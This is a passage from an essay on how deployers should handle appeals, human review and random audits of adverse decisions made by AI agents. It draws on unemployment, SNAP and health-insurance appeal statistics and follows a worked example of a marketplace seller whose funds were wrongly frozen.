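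If investigators find errors in 12% of a state's 150 sampled cases, the state's true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 17%. Investigators also look only at the issue on which the state denied the claim. In the 2024 figures in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, they did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the type of denial, so they could have missed mistakes that only the claimant knew about.

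The two measures can differ widely. In California, reviewers reversed about half of appealed decisions, according to a state report that O'Rourke cites, while the random checks for 2023 found that between 23% and 36% of denials were improper. The figures come from different years, but both are far above the national norm. The sampled rates are a much better guide to what happens to people who don't appeal.

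SNAP, the federal food benefit programme, also checks its refusals and terminations, including the notices it sends. In 2023 reviewers found errors in 44.5% of cases, counting late letters and skipped procedures. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The notice was inaccurate in 18% and vague or hard to understand in 15%. The overall rate barely moved in 2024, when it ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia (all states are listed in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025). Deployers should copy the check on notices, because someone who receives an inaccurate letter may never learn that she had grounds to appeal.

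### Who appeals, and what they want

In Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal said they did not know how or did not expect an answer, according to *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019). A deployer can fix both problems cheaply by putting a link in the notice and promising a reply by a stated date. People may also hold back for reasons that a survey of users would miss. Someone ill enough to need nursing care may have no energy for a dispute, and the neighbour with the leaking ceiling may pay for the repair herself.

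Appealing can be easier in a group. Lyons and colleagues describe a Houston school district that used a secret formula to judge how much teachers' pupils had progressed, and ended some teachers' contracts because of their scores. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that the district had violated their right to due process, because they had too little information to challenge the scores. Few teachers could have fought that case alone. A marketplace should likewise let a sellers' association bring one appeal about a fault that affects many members.

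Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would need to contest a decision. The researchers described a system that Amsterdam had designed but never put to use, which estimated the probability that a reported property was an illegal holiday let. Each participant imagined that the system had flagged them. They wanted to know who was responsible, to get help from the city and from others in the same position, and to talk to the officials in charge so they could make sense of the information.

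Interviews like these show what people ask for, which may differ from what would help them win. Still, they suggest that a form with a text box is a poor substitute for a person who can answer questions. Yurrita and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people wanted to contest the purpose of a system, or the use of automation at all. A reviewer of individual cases can't do much about those complaints, so a deployer needs to pass them to whoever decides what the agent is for.

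### Feeling heard and getting the right answer

How people judge an organisation's procedures affects whether they cooperate with it. Yurrita and colleagues cite the psychologist Tyler's work on this, and warn that an appeal process designed without asking the people affected may not make decisions seem more legitimate or make people feel they have more of a voice.

But a process can feel fair and still get the answer wrong. Suppose a marketplace calls every seller who appeals, listens patiently for ten minutes and then keeps every hold in place. Sellers might well rate this higher than a form that nobody answers, although neither would return any money. Conversely, software that releases a seller's money within a minute of receiving an invoice may give her the right result but leave her feeling that nobody listened.

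A deployer should therefore measure satisfaction and accuracy separately, since treating people better can raise satisfaction without making decisions more accurate. To measure satisfaction, it can ask people who appealed whether they understood the reasons and had a chance to reply. It should compare winners with winners and losers with losers, because people who get their money back are likely to be happier with everything. To check accuracy, it can have an expert decide a random sample of appeals again without seeing the first decision.

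### Reviewers who miss the mistake

A reviewer who notices the right question may still answer it wrongly. In half of the improper unemployment denials about how a job ended, the agency had identified the issue but taken the wrong action, according to O'Rourke. By the time investigators finished, the agencies had themselves corrected only 2% of these denials, compared with 13% of the improper denials over low earnings and 10% of those over other conditions. Some of the workers whose denials were not corrected may have won appeals later.

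These figures concern ordinary officials, many of whom were not checking software. People who review an agent's decisions are also tempted to accept a file because it is fluently and confidently written. The deployer can measure how often its reviewers do this by planting mistakes. Suppose the marketplace takes 40 old cases that it knows the agent got wrong and mixes them in with live appeals. Half of the reviewers see the agent's conclusion at the start. The others see the evidence first and write down their own answer before they see the agent's. If the first group catches 24 of the 40 mistakes and the second catches 34, hiding the conclusion until reviewers have answered is probably worth the extra time. If both catch 24, the problem is something else, perhaps that the file leaves out evidence reviewers need.

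An AI model could do some of the reviewing. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would just give the same result, and it very often will if the same model reads the same file. A different model might catch a slip in reasoning, but it can't catch a false fact that both models accept. In 45% of improper unemployment denials based on low earnings, the agency had followed its procedures and could not have detected the mistake that way, so someone had to find better evidence.

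An AI reviewer could therefore search for missing documents, redo calculations and release money whenever the rule plainly no longer supports a hold. It should not be able to reject an appeal, so a person should decide any that it does not grant. WISeR already divides first decisions this way, as its software can approve a request but not refuse one. But fraudsters will try to fool the AI reviewer with false invoices, so the marketplace would need to cap how much money the reviewer can release.

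People will use AI to write appeals too. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, KFF expects AI tools to help patients and doctors challenge denials. That should benefit people who have a strong case but don't know how to put it. It also makes appeals easy to send. If the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage doubled to 23%, insurers would have to decide about 940,000 appeals a year, up from 470,000 in 2024.

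Reviewers will then learn little from a well-written letter about how strong a case is or how much its sender cares. They should focus on evidence anyway, so the appeal form could ask which fact in the notice is wrong and what shows it. Nadia could answer with one sentence and an invoice. A marketplace shouldn't reject an appeal because AI wrote it, just as it wouldn't reject one because a lawyer wrote it, but it does need to check that the documents are real.

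### How much review a decision deserves

In *Mathews* the Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the cost of an extra safeguard without putting numbers on them, but a deployer can. A review before the agent acts is worthwhile if:

chance the agent is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it × harm avoided > cost of the review + cost of waiting

Suppose the marketplace's agent is wrong in 12% of cases, about the rate for unemployment denials, and a reviewer catches three-quarters of the mistakes. On average, a review then prevents 9% of the harm that a wrong decision would do. Each review takes 20 minutes and costs US$15.

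| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Value of a review | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold US$40 for 14 days | US$5 | US$0.45 | Review on appeal, plus random checks |
| Withhold Nadia's US$4,200 and suspend her listing for 14 days | US$600 | US$54 | Act now, and have a person review it within a day |
| Close a seller's account for good | US$30,000 | US$2,700 | Hear the seller first, and have a person decide |

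Nadia sells two pairs of headphones a day and makes US$20 on each, so two weeks without the listing would cost her US$560. The other US$40 is the cost of borrowing while she waits for her money.

A review is worth much more than US$15 in Nadia's case, but it is better to freeze the money at once and review the hold the next day. A dishonest seller could empty the account while a reviewer reads the file. If 3% of sellers in this position would do that, waiting for the review costs an average of 0.03 × US$4,200 = US$126, while an honest seller whose money is frozen loses only about US$43 by the next day. Freezing first works because a freeze is easy to undo. If the agent had proposed refunding Nadia's 60 buyers, a person should have heard from her first, because the marketplace would have had little hope of getting the money back.

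The calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of harm, which the marketplace has an interest in keeping low. The marketplace should publish its estimates and let an outside reviewer challenge them. It should also measure harm by its effect on the person affected, since forty dollars is trivial to a business but may be a week's food for someone else. Such differences in need were much of the reason *Goldberg* required a hearing before benefits were stopped and *Mathews* did not. The estimate should also include harm to bystanders like Ruth, whose seat the travel agent cancelled. A low score doesn't justify skipping human review where the law already requires it.

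### Nadia's appeal

The agent withholds Nadia's money on Wednesday, 4 November. The marketplace freezes the money and does nothing hard to undo. It sends no refunds, and it keeps her listing's reviews and search ranking for when the listing returns.

On Thursday morning a staff member checks the hold. She carefully repeats the agent's count but wrongly leaves the hold in place, because she has only the invoice the agent found. That afternoon Nadia reads her notice and sends the second invoice.

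Nadia's appeal goes to someone who took no part in the hold or in Thursday's check. He has two working days to answer, since an answer after 18 November would be useless. If he misses the deadline, the marketplace automatically releases the money and restores the listing, unless he has given her a specific reason for needing longer. On Friday he confirms with the supplier that the second invoice is genuine, and lifts the hold.

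The missing serial number is still unexplained. He can ask the brand owner for the packaging and Nadia for photographs of her remaining stock, but the marketplace would have to send her a new notice before holding her money because of the missing number.

Suppose instead that he had rejected the second invoice because it listed the headphones under a supplier's code he didn't recognise. Nadia might well have given up. In the ACA Marketplaces, people who lost an appeal took it to an external reviewer only about 4% of the time in 2024, according to KFF. Nadia's marketplace should therefore send the file, with the record and both invoices, to an outside reviewer without waiting for her to ask, as Medicare Advantage insurers must. The reviewer could ask the supplier what the code means and have an answer within a day or two.

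The marketplace would have to pay for this, but it could pay the same fee whoever wins and rotate cases among several bodies, so that none of them gains by pleasing the marketplace or the sellers. It should also promise in its terms to carry out the result. Otherwise Nadia could win and see nothing change, as has happened to many social media users.

Releasing the US$4,200 doesn't put Nadia back where she was. Her listing was down for two days, which cost her about US$80 in profit, and the marketplace should pay that too. It should also mark the hold as mistaken in her file. Otherwise, another agent may read "funds withheld, suspected counterfeits" next spring and treat her as a repeat offender.

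Finally, the reviewer records that the seller won because the agent had searched the invoices for one listing instead of the whole account. Other sellers must have had the same problem. Suppose the record shows 2,400 holds this year based on the same kind of search. Software adds up all the invoices in those accounts and finds 310 sellers whose invoices covered their sales. Staff check the 310 cases, release any money still on hold, pay for lost sales and correct the sellers' files. None of these sellers has to appeal, including any who didn't know they could. Engineers also change the search to cover the whole account.

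### Paying for review at an agent's volume

One objection is that people can't review millions of decisions as fast as an agent can make them. Suppose the marketplace's agent makes a million adverse decisions a year, and sellers appeal and win as often as Medicare Advantage patients do. Suppose also that the marketplace has staff check the most serious 5% of decisions and sends every rejected appeal to an outside body.

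| Kind of review | Cases a year | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeals | 115,000 | US$15 | US$1,725,000 |
| Staff checks of serious decisions | 50,000 | US$15 | US$750,000 |
| External review of rejected appeals | 22,000 | US$100 | US$2,200,000 |
| Random checks of unappealed decisions | 1,500 | US$90 | US$135,000 |
| **Total** | | | **US$4,810,000** |

That is US$4.81 for each adverse decision, which is easy to justify when the agent withholds thousands of dollars but hard when it withholds forty. External review is the largest expense, so the marketplace could automatically forward only the serious cases and let other sellers request a review. If AI-written letters doubled the number of appeals, the total cost would rise considerably, though the marketplace could offset part of the increase by letting software grant clearly valid appeals.

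Random checks are by far the cheapest item, and their cost hardly depends on volume. A sample of 1,500 decisions can estimate a 12% error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, whether the agent makes one million adverse decisions or ten million. This is why a large American state can use the same quota of 150 as a small one. For decisions too minor to justify much individual review, a sample backed by a search for similar cases is probably the best protection people can realistically get.

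The deployer also controls some of the cost. A marketplace that reverses most of its appealed holds is paying reviewers to correct its agent's mistakes, and each fault it fixes in the agent means fewer appeals next year. If it still can't afford to review the decisions properly, it can have the agent make fewer decisions or take milder steps, such as asking Nadia for another invoice before freezing anything.

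Outsiders can judge whether the money is well spent only if the deployer publishes the numbers of decisions, appeals and reversals, along with the results of its random checks. Percentages alone can leave out important information. KFF points out that under the American rules for health insurers, a company that reports reversing 0% of denials on appeal doesn't have to reveal whether it rejected every appeal or never received one.
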